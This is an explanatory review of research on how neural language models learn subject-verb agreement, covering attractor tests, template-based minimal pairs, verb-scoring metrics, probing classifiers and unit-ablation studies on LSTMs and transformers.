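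Gulordava and colleagues cautiously suggest that ordinary text contains enough information to trigger some syntactic learning in a network with no built-in preference for structure. This leaves open whether such a network learns as people do. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, found that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that no human language has and that people struggle to process. A learner that picks up both natural and unnatural patterns is quite different from the one linguists describe, which is biased towards certain rules from the start.

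### The 2016 sentences again

Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM came close to the supervised 2016 network on that network's Wikipedia test. They sampled 2,000 sentences each with zero, one and two attractors, and used all eligible sentences with three (1,329) and four (347). Both studies drew on Wikipedia, so Gulordava's team first removed 187 test sentences that also appeared in its training text. Its model also greatly outperformed the Google model, based on the results Linzen and colleagues had reported.

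They credited careful tuning but could not say which difference mattered most. In the models that Kuncoro and colleagues retrained, size was one factor, but increasing it from 250 to 350 units made little difference. Networks of both sizes had an error rate of 9.7% with three attractors and about 14% with four.

A larger network did not help either if it had to work letter by letter. A character-level LSTM with 1,800 units receives the "-s" on a plural noun as input, but it has to carry the noun's number across many more steps than a word-level model does. It had the lowest error rate of all the LSTMs when there was no attractor (1.2%), but with four attractors its error rate (27.8%) was twice that of the best word-level model.

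### Networks that build phrases

Even the best of these LSTMs made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none. Kuncoro and colleagues asked whether a network that builds phrases explicitly would do better. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which generate a sentence together with its phrase structure. The network keeps a stack of words and unfinished phrases. When a phrase is complete, a learned function combines its parts into a single vector, which replaces them on the stack.

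After "The flowers in the vase", the network represents the entire subject as one vector, immediately before the verb. Earlier work had found that these vectors resemble the head of the phrase, so this one should be more like "flowers" than "vase". The network has three items on its stack at that point, while an LSTM that reads the same words and phrase markers in sequence has processed fifteen.

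| Attractors | Best plain LSTM | Network that builds phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 8.9% |

The figures are error rates averaged over ten training runs. The phrase-building network's advantage grew with the number of attractors, as expected if recent nouns partly mislead the plain LSTM. With zero or one attractor, the phrase-building network did slightly worse.

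The phrase structures came from a separate parser. An LSTM that received the same phrase markers as extra symbols, but lacked the function that combines them, did no better than a plain LSTM on sentences with several attractors. Information about phrases is therefore apparently not enough on its own.

The parser had read the whole sentence, including the verb, so its structures could also have given away the answer. Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the test on a sample with structures built up word by word, separately for each verb form. The error rate on sentences with four attractors fell from 9.4% to 7.1%, so the leak does not explain the advantage.

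The order in which the network built phrases mattered a little. The figures in the table are for a network that opens and labels each phrase before generating its words. With four attractors, the error rate was 9.9% for a variant that adds the label after the first part of the phrase and 9.7% for one that adds it after the whole phrase.

The phrase-building networks also complicate Gulordava and colleagues' finding that LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to have higher agreement accuracy. Across the 68 LSTMs for each language, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The researchers took this to mean that learning syntax is a natural part of learning to predict words well.

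Yet Kuncoro and colleagues' plain LSTM had a better perplexity than their phrase-building network (72.6 against 77.9) and was clearly worse at agreement when there were several attractors. The two results are compatible. Among LSTMs that differ only in size and training settings, a better-trained one is better at most things. Perplexity is a poor guide to agreement when comparing different designs, because it averages over every word in the text, and very few of those words are verbs that follow several attractors.

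### The first noun

Nonce substitution preserves the position and number of every noun. A model that had learned only a positional rule, such as "agree with the first noun", would therefore give the same answers on nonce sentences as on the originals, and its accuracy would not drop.

In the 2018 poster *The Perils of Natural Behavioral Tests for Unnatural Models*, Kuncoro, Dyer, Hale and Blunsom examined whether LSTM language models exploit the fact that the first noun is usually the subject. Linzen and Baroni report that the models do, giving undue weight to the number of the first noun even when it is not the head of the subject.

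In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) extended the objection to other positional rules. They tested the French rule that a past participle agrees with its object if the object comes first, as in "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the offers that the director has accepted), where "acceptées" is plural because "offres" is. Their LSTM language model was right on 80.8% of 68,497 sentences and on 78.1% of the nonce versions, so it passed by the standard of the 2018 experiment.

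But a rule of agreeing with the last noun would have been right 88.6% of the time, and a rule of agreeing with the first noun 69.5%. Li and colleagues added two more rules, one that follows the last word marked for number and one that follows the more common number among the preceding words. They then sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer.

| Surface rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTM accuracy |
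|---|---|---|
| All four | 32,311 | 96.4% |
| Three | 13,222 | 84.0% |
| Two | 8,869 | 66.5% |
| One | 10,946 | 55.7% |
| None | 3,149 | 34.9% |

A model can do almost as well on nonce sentences as on real ones and still fail on most sentences where surface cues mislead. A bias towards the singular, the more common form in French, may explain part of the failure, since the LSTM got 96.4% of singular participles right and only 51.6% of plural ones. A transformer trained on the same text was still right on 74.1% of the hardest group, so the failure is partly due to LSTMs and not only to the test.

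*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tested more directly whether the best English model of Gulordava and colleagues relies on the subject. The method works backwards through the network to divide the difference between the two verb forms' scores among the input words. At each sum, it splits the credit among the terms in proportion to their values. If the model matches the verb with its subject, the subject noun should receive a large share of the credit and other nouns little.

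Hao ran this on sentences generated from fixed templates. The model was more accurate on templates where the subject more often received the largest share, with a correlation of 0.65. A noun's frequency in the training text made no difference to its share. Hao concludes that the model does match verbs with subjects.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. After phrases like "The surgeon in front of the ministers", the subject received the largest share of the credit in 32% of cases and the other noun in 28%. Much of the credit went to the word "the", which is the same in the singular and plural.

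The model's accuracy on sentences of this type, where the subject is the first noun, rose from 65% when the whole sentence was in lower case to 84% when it began with a capital letter. Accuracy fell slightly with the capital, from 100% to 96%, when the subject was the second noun, as in "The mechanic said the manager laughs".

Hao suggests that a capitalised "The", which appears almost only at the start of a sentence, helps identify which noun is likely to be a subject. That is very close to a first-noun cue, which cannot fully explain the LSTM's results. A model that followed the first noun would fail on the sentences about the mechanic and the manager whenever one was singular and the other plural, and a model that followed the last noun would fail on those about the surgeon and the ministers. The LSTM seems to combine some sensitivity to structure with positional cues that usually give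 the same answer.

### Invented nouns in 2026

Nonce sentences put familiar words in unfamiliar combinations. The model has still seen each noun many times next to words like "is", "are", "this" and "these", so it could have learned separately whether each noun is singular or plural.

Later research shows that agreement accuracy depends partly on the individual words. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of work on language models, reports that accuracy is lower for infrequent verbs and varies between subject nouns, though apparently not because of noun frequency. Some researchers have concluded that language models learn agreement patterns only for particular words, without a general concept of singular and plural.

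Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this with nouns that had no history in text. They added two new words, "wug" and "wugs", to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a transformer that accepts images as well as text. The model received each word as a single unit with its own vector and no spelling, so it could not see the "-s". They started the two vectors at random values and froze the rest of the network, so that training could change only those vectors.

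In one condition the model learned the words from pictures. An image of one imaginary creature had a caption such as "Look at the wug", and an image of several had one such as "Look at the wugs". The captions were otherwise identical, so only the picture indicated the number. The other condition had no pictures, and the text indicated the number, as in "The wug shook its tail before running away" and "The wugs shook their tails before running away". Each word had 15 training examples, and Studdiford and Misra repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

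The test compared the likelihoods of the sentences in 2,800 pairs, with up to three attractors between the new noun and the verb. Both versions of the model did better than chance with every number of attractors, whether they had learned the words from text or from pictures. They did worse than on real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added, as it does for people.

The picture condition is the stronger evidence because no caption ever paired "wugs" with a plural verb or a word like "these". The model must therefore have linked images of several creatures to the same notion of plural that governs its verb forms. The text condition was also easier because Studdiford and Misra decided when to stop training by checking agreement on a separate set of sentences. In the picture condition, they checked only whether the model chose the right word for a new image.

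During training, the vector for "wug" also moved towards those of real singular nouns and the vector for "wugs" towards those of real plurals, in both conditions. Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra had located parts of the network that handle agreement for real nouns. Intervening on those parts had similar effects on sentences with the new nouns, however the model had learned them. This makes it hard to argue that number is only a collection of facts about individual words, at least in these models.

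The experiment does not show how a model finds the subject. Every test sentence has the form "The tiny wugs near the tree jump", with the subject first and the attractors after it in prepositional phrases. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get all 2,800 pairs right, provided it had learned the new word's number.

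## Constructed sentence pairs, and which verbs to compare

An experimenter who writes test sentences instead of collecting them can put the subject wherever the test requires. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs of English sentences. About three quarters of the pairs test subject-verb agreement. The rest test reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and words such as "ever", which need a negation.

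Real text was less suitable for this purpose because difficult constructions are rare in it, and the automatic parsers used to find them make more mistakes as sentences get more complex.

A template is a sentence frame with a short word list for each slot. The simplest template has slots for "the", a subject noun and a verb, and a program generates every combination. Marvin and Linzen kept separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs". Their sentences are dull but plausible, unlike the nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues. When a sentence has two nouns, the templates produce all four combinations of singular and plural.

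### Three models and 84 people

Marvin and Linzen trained three language models on the 90-million-word Wikipedia sample that Gulordava and colleagues had used. These were a 5-gram model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, and an LSTM that learned to predict words and assign each word a detailed grammatical category at the same time, much as in the experiment by Enguehard and colleagues. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences.

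They also showed the pairs to 100 people recruited online, who picked the more acceptable sentence in each. They excluded 16 people who made more than one error on ten simple pairs, which probably raises the human score on simple sentences slightly. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the tested verb in italics.

| Construction | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with categories | People |
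|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author *laughs* | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 79 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Two verbs, short | The senator smiles and *laughs* | 51 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| Two verbs, long | The manager writes in a journal every day and *likes* … | 50 | 61 | 81 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 50 | 57 | 69 | 85 |
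| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater *smile* | 50 | 56 | 74 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents love *swims* | 50 | 52 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 50 | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| The same without "that" | The farmer the parents *love* swims | 50 | 71 | 81 | 79 |

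The 5-gram model got only 79% of the simple pairs right because some of the subject-verb combinations never occurred in its training text, and for those it chose whichever verb form was more frequent. On most of the other constructions it scored 50%, as would any model whose choice does not depend on the subject, because the test has as many plural subjects as singular ones.

The LSTM scored 99% on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", so it wasn't simply matching the verb to the first noun, which would score 50%. But matching the verb to the nearest noun would score 100% on these sentences and 50% across a prepositional phrase, which is not far from the LSTM's results. Training on grammatical categories helped with most constructions but hardly at all with object relative clauses.

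Inside an object relative clause, the verb comes right after its subject, and the distracting noun comes earlier. The LSTM did better than people on these verbs when the sentence contained "that". Marvin and Linzen suggest that nearby nouns interfere most in LSTMs, while people confuse the subject of the main clause with the subject of the embedded one.

### What an average of 50% can hide

The LSTM was not guessing on object relative clauses, even though its accuracy was 50% on a two-way choice. Marvin and Linzen broke down the results for animate subjects and sentences with "that". The last column below follows from their figures, because whenever the model was wrong on a plural subject, it had favoured the singular verb.

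| Main subject | Embedded subject | Example | LSTM accuracy | Pairs where the LSTM favoured the singular verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | The author that the minister likes *laughs* | 83% | 83% |
| singular | plural | The author that the ministers like *laughs* | 51% | 51% |
| plural | singular | The authors that the minister likes *laugh* | 18% | 82% |
| plural | plural | The authors that the ministers like *laugh* | 50% | 50% |

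The four accuracies average 50.5%, and three different strategies would also average about 50%. Guessing at random would score about 50% in every row, always favouring the singular would score 100, 100, 0 and 0%, and agreeing with the nearest noun would score 100, 0, 0 and 100%.

The LSTM combined the last two patterns. It favoured the singular verb in about two thirds of the pairs, so it was right on 67% of the singular subjects and only 34% of the plural ones. Marvin and Linzen note that younger children show a similar default preference for singular verbs. The last column also shows that the number of the main subject, which the verb has to agree with, made practically no difference. With a singular "minister", the LSTM favoured the singular verb in 83% of the pairs after "author" and in 82% after "authors". With plural "ministers", the figures were 51% and 50%.

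The same calculation gives a different result for people, who chose the singular verb after "author" in at least 90% of the pairs and after "authors" in 23% or fewer. They too did better on singular subjects, but the main subject clearly determined their choice.

The LSTM did not always prefer the singular. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, it mostly followed the nearest noun, with a slight preference for the plural. It was right on only 8% of sentences like "The author next to the security guards smiles" and on 33% of those with a plural subject and a singular attractor. It was right on about 85% of sentences with two singular nouns and at least 98% of those with two plural ones.

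The frequency of verb forms is one likely source of such preferences. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested small transformers at many points during training and reported how often each verb form occurs in the training text. "Is" occurs about 2.1 billion times and "are" 0.8 billion times. For the 15 other verbs they tested, the plural form is more frequent because it is also the bare form of the verb. For example, "know" occurs 131 million times and "knows" 11 million.

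Early in training, the models almost always gave "is" more probability than "are", while for the other verbs they favoured the plural. Next they became sensitive to the preceding noun. For "is" and "are", accuracy rose on most plural subjects but fell on singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. Then accuracy rose on all sentence types. Average accuracy over all sentences barely improved until the changes in the separate conditions were well under way, so it didn't show the early changes.

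Four of the seven entries in Marvin and Linzen's list of main verbs for animate subjects are "is/are" with an adjective, which may have contributed to the singular preference. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM leaned towards the plural when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) use a stricter score in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. They treat "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and "The farmers near the clerk know many people" as a single item, and count it as correct only if the model favours the right verb in both. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always favours the same verb form scores 0%. (Hu and colleagues give 50% for such a model, but that is its score when each sentence counts separately.) Scored this way, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM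 could have got at most 18% on object relative clauses with nouns of different number, because it chose the right verb for only 18% of the plural subjects.

### The same test with better-trained LSTMs

Marvin and Linzen concluded that LSTM language models were far from matching people. As with the 2016 language model, more careful training improved the results. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*, trained LSTMs with the same number of units as Marvin and Linzen's on the same text and searched for good training settings. Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, used a three-layer LSTM of about the same total size.

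| LSTM language model | Across a prepositional phrase | Across an object relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin and Linzen | 57% | 50% |
| Kuncoro and colleagues | 89% | 77% |
| Noji and Takamura | 92.6% | 84.5% |
| People | 85% | 85% |

Averaged over all the agreement constructions, the LSTMs of Kuncoro and colleagues scored 87% and people scored 86%. The LSTMs' ten training runs had almost the same perplexity, but their accuracy on object relative clauses had a standard deviation of 11 points. A result from a single trained network, as in the 2018 experiment, can therefore be misleading. A network that builds phrases explicitly still did better than the plain LSTMs, scoring 95% on both constructions with only about a fifth of the training text.

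LSTMs still had more trouble with object relative clauses than with subject relative clauses after direct training on agreement. Noji and Takamura switched verbs in the training sentences between singular and plural, and trained the LSTM to give the correct form a much higher probability than the wrong one. Accuracy rose to 99.8% across subject relative clauses and 93.7% across object relative clauses. When they also added hundreds of thousands of sentences with object relative clauses, the best accuracy on comparable sentences was 97.1%. The rarity of object relative clauses in the training text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, and Noji and Takamura suspect a memory limitation of recurrent networks.

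### Scoring the whole sentence or only the verb

Marvin and Linzen scored whole sentences because in some of their pairs, the word that differs comes before the error. For example, "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the sentences differ at the first word and the error only appears at "ever". Comparing probabilities only at the first word would miss it. Agreement pairs don't have this problem because the verb is both the word that differs and the place where the error appears.

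Let c be the words before the verb, v₊ and v₋ the right and wrong verb forms, and r the rest of the sentence. The difference between the two sentences' log probabilities is

log P(S₊) − log P(S₋) = [log P(v₊ | c) − log P(v₋ | c)] + [log P(r | c, v₊) − log P(r | c, v₋)].

A comparison at the verb uses only the first bracket, while a whole-sentence comparison uses the sum of both. The two methods give opposite results when the second bracket has the opposite sign from the first and is larger in absolute value.

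The second bracket can lower or raise a model's score. Marvin and Linzen report that on object relative clauses, where their LSTM did so poorly, it typically gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so scoring at the verb would probably have given it a better result. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) describe the opposite case in *BLiMP*. If "are numerous" is much more common than "is numerous", a model could give "The cats are numerous" the higher probability even though it favoured "is" after "The cats".

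BLiMP is a larger collection of template-built pairs, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words and phrases, compared with under 200 in the 2018 templates. Warstadt and colleagues used it to compare the two ways of scoring. They found broadly similar results when averaging over many constructions, and saw no strong argument against using whole sentences alone. On subject-verb agreement, however, Transformer-XL did much worse with whole-sentence scoring. The words after the verb often overturned a correct preference at the verb. This is a reason to score at the verb when studying agreement.

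Comparing single words and comparing whole sentences can give very different results in other languages too. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, tested whether models choose the right case ending for Georgian nouns. On subjects of verbs without an object, the multilingual model mBERT was right on every sentence when they compared the noun forms and on 71% when they compared whole sentences. They consider comparing the noun forms more representative, provided that the model has already been given everything that determines the right form. mBERT was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, so multiplying its word probabilities from left to right may account for part of the difference.

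One complication of scoring at the verb is that a verb form can also be a noun, like "needs" in the four-language experiment. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that "The officer" can continue with "experiences joy" or with "experience is overwhelming", so a left-to-right model that favours "experience" there has not necessarily made an agreement error. The problem mostly disappears when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb.

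The other complication is that modern language models split rarer words into pieces. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett tested, "admire" is one piece and "admires" is two. Adding the log probabilities of the pieces gives the word's true log probability, but words with more pieces tend to get lower totals. Averaging over the pieces overcorrects. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged, the two-piece singular scored higher than the one-piece plural in every comparison after the early stages of training.

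### Arbitrary verbs and likely verbs

The choice of verb also affects the result. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right on all simple pairs with "is" or "are" but on only 60% of those with "swims". On long sentences with two verbs, Noji and Takamura's ordinary LSTM scored 13.0% when the tested verb was "like" and 89.9% on the other verbs, for 82.2% overall. "Like" is much more often a preposition than a verb in the training text.

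Newman and colleagues argue that testing a few hand-picked verbs confuses two goals. One is to measure systematicity, which is whether the model favours the correct form for a given sentence whatever the verb, even an improbable one. The other is to measure likely behaviour, which is how often the form is correct when the model itself produces the verb. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and a short list of verbs chosen by the experimenter measures neither reliably.

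They propose a separate metric for each goal. Let L be a large set of verbs, and for each verb ℓ let ℓ₊ be the form that agrees with the subject and ℓ₋ the form that does not. The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the model favours the correct form:

EW = (1/|L|) × Σ 1[P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c)],

where the sum runs over all verbs in L, and 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The model-weighted score is the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

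MW = Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)].

MW is the probability that a word sampled from the model is in the correct form, given that it is a form of one of the verbs in L. Newman and colleagues average both scores over all the sentence beginnings in the test.

Suppose L contains only "be", "open" and "rust", and a model has read "The keys to the cabinet". The probabilities in this example are invented.

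| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Favours the correct form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.360 | is: 0.060 | yes |
| open | open: 0.038 | opens: 0.030 | yes |
| rust | rust: 0.002 | rusts: 0.010 | no |
| Total | 0.400 | 0.100 | 2 of 3 |

Testing only "be" would give the model a perfect score. EW is 2/3 = 0.67, and MW is 0.400/0.500 = 0.80. Swapping the two probabilities for "rust" would raise EW to 1 but MW only to 0.408/0.500 = 0.82, because the model rarely produces that verb.

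EW and MW are on different scales, so an MW below the EW is not evidence of worse grammar. For example, a model that gave the correct form of every verb 51% of that verb's probability and the wrong form 49% would have an EW of 1 and an MW of 0.51.

Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs and kept those for which both forms are single units in a model's vocabulary. This left between 980 and 1,265 verbs, depending on the model, so the scores are not strictly comparable between models. The researchers tested two versions of BERT, a transformer that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides; RoBERTa, which works the same way; and GPT-2, which reads from left to right. Each cell of the table gives, in percent, the score on the original hand-picked verbs, then EW, then MW.

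| Model | Simple | Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | Across a prepositional phrase | Across an object relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with capitals | 100 / 94 / 99 | 89 / 67 / 92 | 93 / 83 / 91 | 91 / 88 / 91 |
| BERT, lower case | 100 / 90 / 98 | 86 / 60 / 92 | 85 / 75 / 83 | 85 / 80 / 86 |
| RoBERTa | 100 / 93 / 98 | 88 / 67 / 92 | 89 / 83 / 87 | 91 / 85 / 88 |
| GPT-2 | 100 / 86 / 90 | 89 / 65 / 96 | 96 / 76 / 84 | 99 / 89 / 95 |

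The equally weighted score is lower than the score on the hand-picked verbs in every cell, so the hand-picked verbs made the models look more systematic than they were. GPT-2's score for agreement across a prepositional phrase fell from 96% to 76% with the larger set of verbs.

Newman and colleagues also recalculated the scores separately for the verbs to which each model gave the highest and lowest probabilities in a given sentence. Models scored up to 40% better on likely verbs than on unlikely ones. For example, on object relative clauses, BERT with capitals had an EW above 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability and below 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. The extreme groups sometimes contain very few verbs, so the exact size of the largest gains is uncertain.

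Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. For the gap in "The senators that the skater … are young", the 2018 list has forms of "like", "hate" and "love". BERT wrongly gave "like" more probability than "likes" and got the other two verbs right. But its most probable verbs, "meets", "encounters" and "sees", were all correct, and "meets" had a probability of 0.20.

### Which goal bears on structure

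Systematicity bears more directly on whether a network has learned the hierarchical rule, because that rule applies to every verb. A network that had learned it and knew the forms of "rust" would favour "rust" over "rusts" after "The keys to the cabinet", even if its training text rarely mentioned keys rusting. A network that gets only likely verbs right may instead have learned which verb forms usually appear in which contexts. MW is more practical, since it estimates how often a model's text will contain agreement errors.

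However, a model that has learned the rule can still have a low EW, because choosing the right form requires knowing which form of the verb is singular as well as identifying the subject. Simple sentences help estimate how many errors come from the verb alone, since they contain no other noun to confuse with the subject. EW was 10 to 15 points lower on sentences with a prepositional phrase than on simple sentences in all four models. Poor knowledge of rare verbs does not easily explain this difference, because the models chose from the same verbs in both cases.

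The clauses after "knew", "said" and "thought" show that the number of verbs and the position of the subject are separate issues. EW was only 60 to 67% in these clauses even though the subject is right next to the verb, so distance does not explain the models' difficulty. An earlier noun does not always cause this much trouble either, since EW was 82 to 97% inside object relative clauses, where another noun also comes first.

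These scores are also averages over all four combinations of singular and plural. An EW of 83% across a prepositional phrase could come from 83% on every combination, or from 100% on sentences where the two nouns match and 66% on those where they don't. Only the second would point to the attractor as the cause. The results still need to be broken down by number, as Marvin and Linzen did, even when more verbs are tested.

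The templates also determine where the subject appears. In the 2018 sentences, the subject is always either the first noun or the noun nearest the verb. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) uses sentences in which it is neither, with one prepositional phrase before the subject and another between the subject and the verb, as in "Near the trees the dog by the cats barks". When both of the other nouns differ in number from the subject, a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun or the nearest noun will choose the wrong form. The experiment also varies whether the verb appeared with that subject in training. In the condition with unseen pairings, neither the subject nor the other two nouns occurred in a training sentence with the tested verb, so the model cannot rely on recalling which nouns that verb goes with.

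## Reading number from the hidden states of an LSTM

The English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released chooses the right verb form in about four fifths of their original sentences. Its probabilities do not show how it keeps track of the subject's number, or why it sometimes fails to. Two research groups examined the network's internal states to find out. The network has two layers of 650 units, and each unit has a memory cell and a hidden activation, which is the value it passes on to other units. Together, these 2,600 values are the network's entire record of the sentence after each word.

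### How to train a probe

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, developed the method on a recurrent network with only 15 units that did arithmetic. The network read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and had to output the result. It could work out each bracket separately and store the results, or keep a running total and flip signs where necessary. After the "3", the first strategy requires the value 2 − 3 = −1, and the second requires 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

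Hupkes and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the bracket values from the network's state and another to predict the running totals. On expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.52 for the bracket values and 0.95 for the running totals, so the network was probably computing something close to a running total. Plots of single units had given only hints, since they miss anything that several units encode together.

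A probe for number in a language model works the same way, except that the state after every word in a sentence gets the same label, the number of the subject. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear classifier because it should only read out what is in the state, not compute anything complicated. They warned that a more powerful classifier might infer features that the network does not use.

### Number, word by word

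In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues applied this method to the 2018 LSTM. They used 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb to train ten probes, one each for the hidden activation, the memory cell and the three gates in each of the two layers. They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Each test set had only 50 to 100 sentences. The table gives probe accuracy averaged over the words of the sentence.

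| Part of the LSTM | LSTM chose the right verb | LSTM chose the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden activation | 74% | 57% |
| First layer, memory cell | 76% | 58% |
| First layer, gates | 68–69% | 55–56% |
| Second layer, hidden activation | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, memory cell | 91% | 65% |
| Second layer, gates | 86–87% | 60–61% |

The probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb, and less accurate in between. Yet the LSTM must have kept the number between the subject and the verb, or it could not have chosen the verb form. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it stored the number in a different form there. They trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it on all the other positions. Their sentences followed the pattern "keys to the cabinet over there are", with an attractor three words after the subject.

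Probes trained at the subject or at the verb worked poorly at other positions, while probes trained on the words in between worked well on each other's positions. So the LSTM seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way on the words between the subject and the verb.

In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and the following word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor it fell below chance, while in the other sentences it dipped only slightly. The below-chance accuracy suggests that the states now indicated the opposite number, presumably that of the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues take it to mean that the states no longer contained any information about number, but then the probe should have been right about half the time.

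### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can reach high accuracy because it has learned the task from its labels, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs that read in both directions. For comparison, they made a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

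| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. But the second probe's large hidden layer let it memorise nearly all the random tags, so its high accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real and random tags selectivity, and recommend probes for which it is high.

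Control tasks are an imperfect way to evaluate probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they hardly resemble natural language, because they always give a word the same tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag.

Memorisation is less of a problem for the LSTM probes, at least between the subject and the verb. After "keys to the", the probe has to recover the number of a noun two words back, and the last word the network read, "the", is the same whether the subject was "key" or "keys".

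Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Linzen and Baroni describe a 2018 experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. To turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, a network has to move "do" to the front, but one that follows a linear rule moves "don't" because it comes first. Probes could recover both words from the networks' states with high accuracy, whichever one the networks relied on.

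Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar problem with a probe that sorts statements into true and false. The model's features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove its behaviour. Researchers can find out which information a network uses only by changing its states and checking whether its output changes.

### Nudging the states

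Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes to do this. They paused the LSTM right after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the subject's true number. They then shifted the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers slightly, so that the probe's prediction came closer to the truth. After that, the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual. For a linear probe with the usual measure of error, the shift is

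h′ = h + η(y − p)v,

where h is the state, v the probe's weights, p the probability that the probe gives to "plural", and y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. They set the step size η to 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.3, the shift is 0.35 times v. If the probe is already 98% sure, it is only 0.01 times v.

After the nudge, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences of the 2018 test and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). The nudge changed these to −6.44 for "suggest" and −5.69 for "suggests". The log probabilities of "in" and "2003" changed by less than 0.03, so the nudge did not disrupt the LSTM's other predictions.

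Linzen and Baroni call this compelling evidence of a kind that few probing studies provide. It shows that the direction the probe found affects the choice of verb, but the gain on the original sentences is only three more correct answers out of 41. The nonce sentences give firmer support, with about 18 more out of 369. Giulianelli and colleagues do not report the effect of an equally large shift in a random direction or of a shift towards the wrong number. The method requires the right answer in advance, so it can test what the LSTM uses but cannot improve its agreement on new text.

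### Switching off one unit at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same LSTM without starting from a probe. They set the activation of each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement tests. Most of their test sentences came from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural.

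Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy with all its units and with each of these two removed one at a time. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Example | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
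| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
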